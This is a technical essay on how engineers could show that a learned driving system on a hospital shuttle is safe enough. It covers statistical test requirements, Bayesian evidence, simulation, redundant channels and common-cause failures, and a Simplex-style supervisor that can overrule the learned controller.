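To support aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, one aircraft would need to fly 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. The shuttle's limit for harmful driving decisions, 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, would require 50 million hours without one. A hundred shuttles, each running 3,000 hours a year, would take 167 years to reach that total.

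A system also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. If the learned driver averages one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, it has a 5 percent chance of completing the 3,000 failure-free hours needed to support that rate. To have a 90 percent chance, it would have to average about one error per 28,000 hours.

Butler and Finelli similarly argued that testing could not establish failure rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour for life-critical real-time software. They calculated how long engineers would have to wait to see a single failure. For a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a 10-hour mission, the expected wait is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but they thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies. One failure is also too few for a statistically satisfactory estimate. They treated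 the program as a black box, so their argument applies equally to a trained network.

Littlewood summarizes a rule of thumb from his 1993 paper with Lorenzo Strigini by saying that a system that has worked for a given time without failure has only a 50:50 chance of working that long again before it fails. A shuttle that has run for 3,000 hours without failure would have an even chance of failing in the next 3,000. This assurance is weaker than the 3/n bound may suggest, because the bound gives the highest plausible failure rate and leaves open how much better the system might be.

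According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the 3/n rule also requires that testers detect every failure and that future inputs have the same distribution as those in the test. They insist that the distributions be "identical" rather than "similar", and give the example of software that stops performing its critical function when a particular combination of inputs activates a hidden maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the operating records but occasionally occurs in a new application, the records contain no evidence of the failures it will cause.

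Both conditions are hard to meet for a learned driver. If the network misses a cyclist who turns off before the shuttle reaches her, the failure may go unnoticed. The inputs also change whenever the hospital opens a new entrance or the seasons change, so 3,000 hours in summer don't support a claim about the failure rate in winter.

### Testing the driver and the supervisor separately

Splitting the system makes the required testing look much more manageable. The engineers need 3,000 failure-free hours to support a rate of 10⁻³ per hour for the learned driver. The supervisor and fallback controller are allowed to fail on at most 6 in 100,000 demands, which by the same rule requires 50,000 demands without a failure. If each recorded or simulated demand takes ten seconds to replay, the second test takes about six days.

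Butler and Finelli explain that a system that receives inputs rarely can be tested in less time, because the tests can run faster than inputs arrive in use. Their example needs 1.14 million years of testing at 10 inputs a second, but 1.3 years if the system receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test. They set such slow systems aside because a flight-control program has to respond continuously, but a supervisor that has to prevent one dangerous error every 1,000 hours is closer to a system with one input a day.

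Real demands are hard to collect. At one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, the learned driver would need 50 million hours to produce 50,000 of them, as long as testing the whole shuttle would take. Splitting the system saves time only if the engineers can create demands artificially, and those demands must resemble the driver's real failures in kind and frequency. If the engineers shift the planned path half a metre to one side 50,000 times, they learn how well the supervisor catches shifted paths, but not whether it would detect a pedestrian whom the driver has missed and whose dark, wet coat also returns few lidar pulses.

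The British nuclear power station Sizewell B shows how much this condition matters. Engineers needed about 46,000 failure-free demands on its reactor protection software to claim, with 99 percent confidence, at most one failure in 10,000 demands, and they ran a test of this size. But according to Littlewood, the tests were not statistically representative of operational demands, so they could not directly support a reliability figure. Experts considered all the evidence and agreed on one failure in 1,000 demands, ten times worse than the original requirement. This proved sufficient when the plant's safety case was re-examined. The shuttle's supervisor needs a stricter figure than Sizewell's original requirement, and engineers know less about the mistakes it has to catch.

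### Prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge when estimating its failure rate. They begin with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. When a test produces few or no failures, the updated estimate depends heavily on the prior, which assessors can seldom justify in every detail.

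*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the vehicle meets its engineering goal. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence after the test.

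Zhao and colleagues applied a Bayesian method to the claim that an autonomous vehicle causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who averaged 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. A standard calculation by the RAND Corporation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million miles without a death to support this claim. With the Bayesian method, assessors need 69 million miles if they are already 90 percent confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than humans, and 476 million if they are only 10 percent confident.

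In the favourable case, most of the final confidence exists before the road test, which adds little. Confidence of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1, and the target of 95 percent means 19 to 1, so the test has to roughly double the odds. In the worst case, a vehicle that misses the goal is only just more dangerous than a human driver. Such a vehicle would complete 69 million miles without a death about 47 percent of the time, so this result roughly doubles the odds.

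Assessors therefore need a good reason for the initial 90 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this reason could come from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify conventionally. In the shuttle, these subsystems are the supervisor and the fallback controller, but verifying their code would not establish the supervisor's coverage.

Even with a strong prior, testing the whole shuttle would take too long. Prior confidence of 90 percent that its failure rate is a hundred times lower than required would cut the test from 50 million hours to about 12.6 million, which would take a hundred shuttles 42 years. The learned driver's test would fall from 3,000 hours to about 750, a more useful reduction if engineers could justify that much confidence in a network.

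Failures during the test can reverse the advantage. If 43 deaths occur, the standard method requires about 5 billion miles to support a claim that the death rate is 20 percent below the human average. The conservative method requires 79 billion miles, even with the strong prior.

Salako and Muhammad found further problems when they extended the method to a monitor that allows or rejects a vehicle's planned path. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily, but the records may not identify which failure occurred. An assessor who ignores this distinction may conclude that a modest number of further correct decisions restores confidence after one failure. In one example, about a thousand times as many were needed once they distinguished the two types. In another, where the assessor accepted that one type of failure might be impossible, no number was enough.

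They also examined what happens if assessors doubt that successive decisions are independent. Worst-case confidence first rose with each failure-free decision but eventually fell towards zero, because a long run without failures may just mean that conditions stayed easy. For example, a shuttle may drive all summer without an error because it encountered little that could cause one.

### Simulation

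Simulation can provide far more driving than any fleet. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, an article by the driverless taxi company Waymo, puts the company's simulated driving in the tens of billions of miles. Engineers can use simulation to repeat dangerous situations safely and encounter rare ones sooner. Waymo found that replaying recorded traffic is not enough because the other vehicles don't respond to the simulated car, so its engineers use simulated traffic that does.

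Simulated hours count towards a failure rate only if the simulator produces the situations that cause failures about as often as they occur on the road. Suppose reflections on wet tram rails cause one dangerous error per 10,000 hours of driving, and the shuttle's simulator doesn't reproduce those reflections. A billion simulated hours without a dangerous error would suggest a rate of at most 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, while the real rate would be at least 10⁻⁴. Running more simulated hours would lower the bound without making it more accurate.

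Littlewood notes that the aircraft and nuclear industries have long been able to simulate operation accurately. A simulated street is harder to validate because it has to reproduce the behaviour of people and the appearance of everything the cameras see. Waymo maintains that nothing replaces driverless experience, since simulation and human supervision may hide the problems that new situations pose.

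Simulation is better for finding errors than for showing that they are rare. If the supervisor misses a simulated pedestrian, engineers have found a weakness to investigate, even if they don't know how often it would matter on the road.

### Fleet mileage

Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. The article doesn't give the number of fatal crashes, so this calculation assumes there were none. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. This is above the 2013 human average of 1.09, so the record would not show that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers were that year. The same would be true for any human average below 1.5. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the 2013 average would complete 200 million miles without a death about 11 percent of the time.

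The total does limit how high the death rate could plausibly be. If Waymo's cars caused five deaths per 100 million miles, a record with no deaths would be almost impossible. The total is much more informative about frequent events. Suppose human drivers have a certain type of minor crash once per million miles. They would have about 200 such crashes over the same distance, and if the fleet had 100, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

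Any comparison with human drivers also has to involve similar vehicles and driving conditions. A national average includes rural roads, bad weather and old cars, whereas a taxi fleet drives recent vehicles in selected cities. Even a clearly lower death rate for the fleet could partly reflect these differences.

The evidence falls further short of the shuttle's target when measured in hours. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, 200 million miles take 10 million hours, a fifth of the 50 million needed for the shuttle. The mileage also reflects the performance of the complete vehicle, including a separate layer that checks the planned paths, so it doesn't give the failure rate of the learned driver alone.

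### What remains after retraining

The 200 million miles combine the records of many software versions, because Waymo regularly retrains its models with data from the fleet. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software that engineers tested, and that each version needs some road testing of its own.

Correcting a program can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how harmful that fault could be. For safety-critical software, Littlewood recommends treating a corrected program as a new one and counting only the failure-free operation since the last correction. This caution seems even more appropriate for a neural network, since retraining it to perform better in fog can also change how it behaves in sunshine.

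Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the earlier evidence assessors can keep, since discarding all of it may seem wasteful when most updates are improvements. In their example, the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 |
| 99 percent | 19 million |
| 80 percent | 170 million |

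With 80 percent confidence that it is no worse than the old version, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. The old version started with 90 percent confidence that it was a hundred times safer than humans, whereas the new one has only this weaker assurance. The old mileage is therefore useful only if engineers can show that an update does almost no harm, and 99 percent confidence is a demanding standard for a retrained network.

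Another approach is to extrapolate the improvement from version to version, but this becomes slower as the system improves. Frequent faults appear first, and once engineers correct them, the remaining ones take longer to find and contribute less to the failure rate. In one program that Butler and Finelli analyzed, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

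Retraining may also fail to correct the known problem. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network handles everything from sensor input to driving commands.

The shorter tests are easier to repeat. A hundred shuttles can drive 3,000 hours in three ten-hour days, so their operator could retest the learned driver after each update, provided those days include the conditions that matter. Engineers can also run the new network on images from recorded drives and look for errors its predecessor didn't make.

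Updating the learned driver may invalidate the evidence for the supervisor, even if nobody changes the supervisor's code. The supervisor's probability of failure on demand depends on its inputs, which include the learned driver's mistakes. Suppose the old network often placed cyclists too far to the left, and the supervisor caught this reliably. If the new network places them correctly but sometimes overlooks pedestrians beside parked vans, the 50,000 earlier demands tested the supervisor on errors that no longer occur. The engineers then need a new set of demands drawn from the new network's mistakes, and that network has driven very little.

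## Redundant channels and the failures they share

Redundancy can sometimes shorten these tests. Suppose the shuttle may miss at most one obstacle in a million. By the 3/n rule, engineers would have to test it on 3 million obstacles without a miss. They could instead build two channels, each a complete path from sensing to command that can do the job alone. If each channel misses one obstacle in a thousand and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. Testing each channel takes about 3,000 obstacles. If the channels tend to miss the same obstacles, these shorter tests are no longer enough to show that the shuttle meets its target.

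### Comparing two channels and voting among three

In duplication with comparison, two channels do the same job and the machine stops when their outputs differ. If each channel is wrong with probability p and the errors are independent, both are wrong with probability p². An error gets through only if the two wrong outputs also agree, so the probability of this is at most p². The probability that exactly one channel is wrong, which stops the machine, is 2p(1 − p). With p = 10⁻³, an error gets through in at most one case in a million, and the machine stops in about one case in 500.

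A machine that has to keep running needs a third channel, so that two can outvote one. Two-out-of-three voting fails if exactly two channels are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The sum is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in a million for p = 10⁻³. This is three times the figure for the pair, because three different pairs can fail together, but a single error no longer stops the machine.

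Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, show how much these formulas depend on the assumption that the programs fail independently. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and run once a second, voting reduces the probability of failure in an hour of operation to about 10⁻⁸ under that assumption. Without it, the probability could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

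Voting on the output of object detectors requires choosing what counts as agreement. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three rules for merging several detectors' reports. In the following table, three independent detectors each miss a real pedestrian with probability 10⁻³ and report a non-existent one with the same probability. These numbers are illustrative.

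| An object counts if | Missed pedestrian | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| any detector reports it | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| at least two report it | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| all three report it | 3 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ |

Accepting any report protects pedestrians best, but the shuttle would brake for nothing three times as often as with one detector.

Driving paths are harder to vote on than the positions of detected objects. If one network proposes to pass a parked van and another to wait behind it, both may be right, and a path halfway between the two could hit the van. Engineers can compare object positions instead, but that leaves the planning unchecked.

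### Copies of one network

The cheapest way to get three channels is to install the same trained network three times. As with the shuttle's two computers, this protects against a burnt-out processor but not against the network's mistakes. If the network doesn't recognize a pedestrian carrying a large cardboard box, all three copies miss her. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) warns of this and recommends using different models.

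Copies of the same software can be less likely to fail together if their inputs differ a little. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report that a pair of loosely coupled Tandem computers running the same software survived 82 percent of software failures, because many faults appear only in particular states and the two machines were rarely in the same one. The benefit varies greatly from fault to fault. When researchers slightly changed a program's input after a failure, the chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99 percent.

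The shuttle's engineers could connect each copy to a different camera, which would help when a raindrop covers one lens. But separate cameras would do little to help the copies recognize the woman with the box if the training images contained nobody like her.

### The beta factor

Hardware engineers have a simple model for common-cause failures, which are failures of several channels from one shared cause. They divide each channel's failures into a share β, which hits all channels at once, and a remainder that occurs independently. For two channels, the probability that both fail is

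βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If each of two channels misses an obstacle with probability 10⁻³ and a tenth of those misses are shared, both channels miss it with probability about 10⁻⁴. Shared misses contribute 10⁻⁴ to this figure and independent misses only 8.1 × 10⁻⁷. If all misses were independent, the probability would be 10⁻⁶, about a hundred times lower.

| Share of misses in common (β) | Both channels miss, per million obstacles |
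|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 percent | 2 |
| 1 percent | 11 |
| 10 percent | 101 |
| 100 percent | 1,000 |

Even at a β of 0.1 percent, half of the joint misses come from the shared cause. Adding a third channel hardly helps, because the 10⁻⁴ from the shared cause remains however many channels there are.

Engineers can estimate β for valves and relays from records of similar installations and from a review of what the channels share, such as a power supply or maintenance crew. Two newly trained networks have no such records. Their β also depends on conditions, since two camera-based networks might share few of their misses on a clear day but most of them in fog.

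β may even rise as the networks improve. Suppose developers eliminate half of the misses unique to each channel but none of the shared ones. Each channel's miss rate falls from 10⁻³ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, and β rises from 10 to 18 percent. The probability that both miss stays at about 10⁻⁴, even though each channel's miss rate has nearly halved.

### Independent teams, one specification

If copies share their mistakes, an obvious remedy is to have different people build each channel. In N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, several teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification, without consulting each other. The computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Advocates expected independent teams to produce programs that fail independently.

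In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. The Airbus A310 already used two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed.

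For Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could use any reference books but were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

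Individually, six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), about 127 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

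About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that tests catch unique mistakes more easily than shared ones. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

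Knight and Leveson answered the objection that students are not professional programmers by saying that the student with the most experience of real-time software had written a program with several of the shared faults. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study on other grounds, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it.

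The experiment rejected independence for one small program, but it did not show that diversity is useless. Littlewood and colleagues point out that two-out-of-three voting among the same 27 programs reduced failures by a factor of about ten on average. Some voting groups were still less reliable than some single programs, so the average is weak evidence of how reliable the particular three channels in a vehicle will be.

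### Why separate work doesn't make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs can fail together even if the teams writing them work in complete isolation. They considered all the programs that teams might write from a specification and defined the difficulty θ(x) of an input x as the share of these programs that fail on it.

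Suppose engineers pick two programs at random, independently of each other. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². The probability of joint failure in use is the average of this square over the inputs that occur, written E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The squared average is the prediction under independence. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult, which seems very unlikely for driving. The extra failures occur because an input on which one program fails is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

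For example, suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard and each program fails on them with probability 0.1, while no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 10⁻⁶, but the actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴. This matches the earlier result for a β of 10 percent, even though the programs need not contain the same mistake.

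Voting among three programs can fail more often than a single program. In the example above, the vote fails with probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is still better than one program. Suppose instead that one input in 800 is hard and that 80 percent of programs fail on it. A single program again fails once in a thousand inputs, but the vote fails 1.12 times in a thousand, because the majority is usually wrong on hard inputs. For networks, hard inputs might be people of a kind that no developer's training images include.

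### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to versions that developers build by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and for methods A and B

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Two different methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

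Suppose a camera-based channel misses 10 percent of obstacles when the sun is low, a lidar-based channel misses 10 percent in heavy spray, and neither misses any otherwise. Each condition occurs 1 percent of the time.

| Low sun and spray | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| never occur together | 0 |
| occur together by chance | 10⁻⁶ |
| always occur together | 10⁻⁴ |

The shuttle's result depends on the local weather as much as on the channels. If showers often clear just before sunset, low sun and spray from traffic will often occur together, and the true figure may be closer to the bottom row.

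Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also warned that a very different method can be a poor choice if it is much less reliable. If a crude lidar detector missed one obstacle in five in all conditions, combining it with the camera channel would give a joint miss rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Two separately developed camera channels with the same difficulty would have a lower joint miss rate of 10⁻⁴.

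### How much do learned models share?

Developers often combine networks in an ensemble, for example by training the same architecture several times from different random starting values, called seeds. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* recommends ensembles on the grounds that their models make independent errors. Using different seeds doesn't ensure that errors are independent, because all the networks learn from the same images.

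Eckhardt and Lee's model applies here, with an image's difficulty defined as the share of training runs that produce a network that gets it wrong. Littlewood and colleagues thought that engineers could rarely estimate difficulty for conventional software, because they would need many separately written programs. Training a small network 20 times is much easier than hiring 20 teams, so developers can run all 20 networks on the same images and count how many fail on each image. They can't estimate difficulty this way for situations that their images don't include.

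Nagao and Machida measure overlap object by object. Suppose a street scene contains a person, a bicycle and a dog, and two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. The share of objects found by at least one detector is two thirds, and the share found by both is one third. These shares limit what any voting rule can achieve, because no rule can recover the dog that both detectors missed or would discard the person that both found. They applied the measures to images from a driving simulator, using different detection models and several cameras on one vehicle, and propose using them to choose models whose errors complement each other.

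The upper limit is optimistic, since reaching it requires a rule that always picks whichever detector is right. The measures also treat all objects alike, so a missed car on the far side of a car park counts as much as a missed child in front of the shuttle. Theory is little help in predicting the overlap. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists bounds on error correlations as something researchers still have to derive, even for simple models.

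*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with coding agents, which are language models that write and test programs. The experiment combined five agent systems and 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, whereas 115 such failures would be expected if the programs failed independently.

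Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these 21, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using another company's agent often made no difference, since in 87 of those 121 pairs the two programs came from different agents. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

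Ron and colleagues found that two-out-of-three voting lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and they regard this as strong support for N-version programming with coding agents. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting was less effective against mistakes the programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

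How large such a gain appears also depends on the measure. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines "redundancy effectiveness" as the reliability gain from voting divided by the gain expected if failures were independent. Suppose voting should lower the shuttle's miss rate from 10⁻³ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ if failures were independent, but lowers it only to 10⁻⁴. Its redundancy effectiveness is then about 90 percent, even though the shuttle misses over 30 times as many obstacles as expected.

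### Measuring overlap in tests

At moderate failure rates, engineers can directly measure how often two channels fail together. If each channel has a miss rate of 10⁻³, testing both on 100,000 representative obstacles would produce about 100 misses per channel. The expected number of joint misses is 0.1 if the channels fail independently and about 10 if β is 10 percent, so the test would easily distinguish the two cases.

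It is difficult to show that joint failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could run them for 100 years and most likely see no joint failure. They might then assume that the versions fail independently and claim a joint failure rate hundreds of times lower than the true one. To support a joint miss rate of 10⁻⁶ without that assumption, the shuttle's engineers would again need 3 million obstacles without a joint miss.

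### Inputs designed to fool several models

These calculations describe inputs that arise by chance, whereas an adversarial input is one that an attacker has deliberately altered to make a model fail. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which changing a single pixel drastically altered a network's output. An alteration designed for one network can also transfer, meaning that it causes errors in another network the attacker has never seen. Networks trained for the same task on similar images may rely on the same visual features, which would make transfer easier.

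An attacker who knows several networks can also search for a change to the input that makes them all fail. Average failure rates are then of little use, because the attacker chooses the input. In the earlier example, where 1 percent of inputs are hard, both channels fail on one random input in 10,000, but on one in 100 if an attacker presents only hard inputs.

Adding a different kind of sensor makes some of these attacks harder. A printed pattern on a coat may hide its wearer from two camera networks, but the lidar still measures a solid object of about the right size. The attacker would also have to distort the lidar's measurements or cause the software to misinterpret them.

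### What different channels still have in common

Bansal and colleagues argue that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to the correlated faults common in learned components, and that using different algorithms or sensors can reduce the correlation. The size of the reduction depends on what the channels still share.

| Difference between channels | Failures it can separate | What the channels may still share |
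|---|---|---|
| Seed or architecture | Peculiarities of one trained network | Training images, labels, sensors |
| Training data | Gaps in one data set | Labelling rules, sensors, situations missing from both sets |
| Development team | One team's design and coding mistakes | Requirements, textbooks, common misconceptions |
| Camera and lidar or radar | Darkness, glare, a broken sensor | Weather, hidden objects, maps, clocks |
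| Learned and geometric method | Objects unlike the training data | Sensor measurements, requirements |

The physical case for redundancy is clearest when the channels use different types of sensor. Waymo uses lidar for precise three-dimensional shapes, cameras for reading signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar for measuring speed and seeing through heavy rain, fog or dust. Waymo describes the combination as redundant, but gives no figures in its article for how often the sensors fail together. Some tasks depend on a single type of sensor. Radar can't tell whether a light is red, so if a camera is covered, the vehicle loses that information unless another camera can see the light.

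A system with several sensors has only one channel if a single network combines all their data. That network can make a mistake even when every sensor works perfectly, and no other path produces a command to check against the network's.

Bansal and colleagues avoid dependence on training data by using a geometric lidar detector, which finds obstacles from distance measurements without learning what they look like. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With illustrative values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, this covers anything at least 30 centimetres high at a distance of 20 metres, including the woman with the cardboard box. The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, so the detector can't distinguish a pedestrian from a bin, and it holds only if the lidar measurements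 meet its assumptions.

Engineers can look for shared causes by tracing each channel back to its inputs. Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph in which any arrow between functions can also carry a fault. If the same program prepares the lidar data for both a learned and a geometric detector, an error in that program can reach both. A wrong clock can also affect both channels, as can an outdated map that leads them to ignore a new crossing.

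Labelling errors are easier to overlook because they are introduced before the vehicle is built. Suppose two companies train networks on different images but buy labels from the same supplier, whose staff mark only people who are standing. Both networks may then fail to detect someone who has fallen. A test set from that supplier wouldn't reveal the problem, since its labels omit the same people. Automatic labelling carries a similar risk if the same model labels the training data for both channels.

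Separate teams also can't correct a requirement that is wrong for all of them. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software on the A320, A330 and A340, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing considered communication between software and system engineers an important defence against errors in the requirements, and keeping the teams apart would have restricted it. Both companies did use more than one type of processor. Separating teams can therefore reduce the coding mistakes that versions share, but it can also make errors in the requirements harder to notice.

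The shuttle's learned driver and its supervisor still share the lidar. If dark, wet clothing hides people from both in 1 percent of the driver's dangerous errors, the supervisor will miss those errors, and its failure rate will be over 160 times the illustrative allowance of 6 in 100,000.

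## Supervisory software that can overrule the learned controller

Two channels that both have to drive well tend to fail in the same hard scenes. Engineers can instead pair the learned controller with software that does much less. The shuttle's fallback controller only has to stop the shuttle without hitting anything, which is a small enough task for engineers to analyse thoroughly. It cannot steer around a parked van or merge with traffic. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental, since the safe controller doesn't have to do everything the advanced one can.

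This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture, and Bansal and colleagues credit the computer scientist Lui Sha with pioneering it. It has three parts: a high-performance controller without any safety guarantee, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while the equipment was running. A neural network can serve as the high-performance controller because the monitor doesn't depend on how the network works.

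In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues compare the architecture to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and set of brakes. The student may drive as long as the instructor can still prevent an accident. The instructor therefore has to brake before a crash becomes unavoidable, which may be before the student has done anything obviously wrong.

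### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. A state is a list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, such as its speed and its distance from an obstacle. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the region as the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the system cannot leave in one time step under the fallback controller. The fallback controller can therefore run indefinitely without the system reaching an unsafe state.

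The shuttle needs 8 metres to stop from 25 km/h. If a stationary obstacle is 10 metres ahead, the shuttle is in the recoverable region. At 6 metres, the shuttle is outside that region even though it hasn't hit anything yet, and braking only reduces the impact speed to about 13 km/h.

The supervisor also has to consider what happens before its next check. The shuttle receives a new path every tenth of a second and covers 0.7 metres in that time. If the obstacle is 8.5 metres away, the shuttle could still stop, but after another tenth of a second at the same speed it could not, so the supervisor must switch now. When it must switch also depends on the learned driver's command. At 9 metres the shuttle can safely hold its speed for one more step, but accelerating at 1.5 metres per second squared would require 9.1 metres.

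Phan and colleagues list three ways to make this check:

- Engineers shrink the region in advance by the furthest the state could move in one step, and the supervisor switches when the state leaves the smaller region.
- The supervisor simulates the proposed command for one step.
- The supervisor calculates every state that the system could reach in one step, which also allows for uncertainty.

They applied the second method to a small rover with 32 distance sensors. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover brakes in 0.2 metres. It must also keep a clearance of 0.2 metres, plus a centimetre for obstacles that protrude between two sensor beams. At top speed, the supervisor therefore switches away from the network if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres. It returns control to the network only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, so that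 the two controllers don't keep alternating. In 10,000 runs from random starting points, the supervisor switched away from the network in 456.

The supervisor must switch to the fallback controller early if the fallback can do little to correct a mistake. In another of their experiments, a network sets the insulin dose for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fallback can only turn off the pump. It cannot remove insulin the patient has already received, so the supervisor has to reject an excessive dose even if the patient's blood sugar is still normal.

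The definition of the region does not specify how quickly the system returns to normal operation. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticize existing fallback designs for guaranteeing recovery without a time limit, and propose a method that includes a deadline.

### Balancing a pendulum

Nesti and colleagues tested the architecture on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole swings freely at the arm's end. The controller has to keep the pole upright by moving the arm. The state is a vector x of four numbers, the angles of the arm and the pole and the speeds at which they change. This vector is zero when the pole is upright and everything is still. The learned controller is a neural network with 769 adjustable values, trained in simulation, and the fallback is a standard linear controller.

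Nobody can calculate the pendulum's exact recoverable region with a formula. Nesti and colleagues therefore estimated it with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in four dimensions, that should fit inside the true region. The ellipsoid contains all states for which

xᵀPx < 1,

where P is a 4 × 4 matrix that determines how much each deviation counts. The result is a single number that they call an instability index. In a simplified, illustrative version with two variables, the index might be (angle/10)² + (speed/50)². A pole that leans 6 degrees and isn't moving then has an index of 0.36. If it is also falling at 40 degrees per second, the index is 1, although neither value would be alarming alone.

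The system works as follows:

1. A separate controller swings the pole up from its hanging position.
2. When the index falls below 1, the fallback controller takes over and steadies the pole.
3. When the index falls below 0.1, the network takes control.
4. If the index reaches 1, the supervisor switches to the fallback controller, which keeps control until the index is below 0.1 again.

The gap between 1 and 0.1 prevents rapid switching. Nesti and colleagues chose the lower value by experiment.

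The safety monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and the control task every 4. In each control period, the trusted software sends the state to the network and must receive a command back. In 10,000 measurements, this round trip took between 289 and 3,975.657 microseconds, so the longest was only 0.6 percent shorter than the 4 milliseconds available. Measurements can't rule out a longer delay, so the monitor also checks that the network's commands are fresh.

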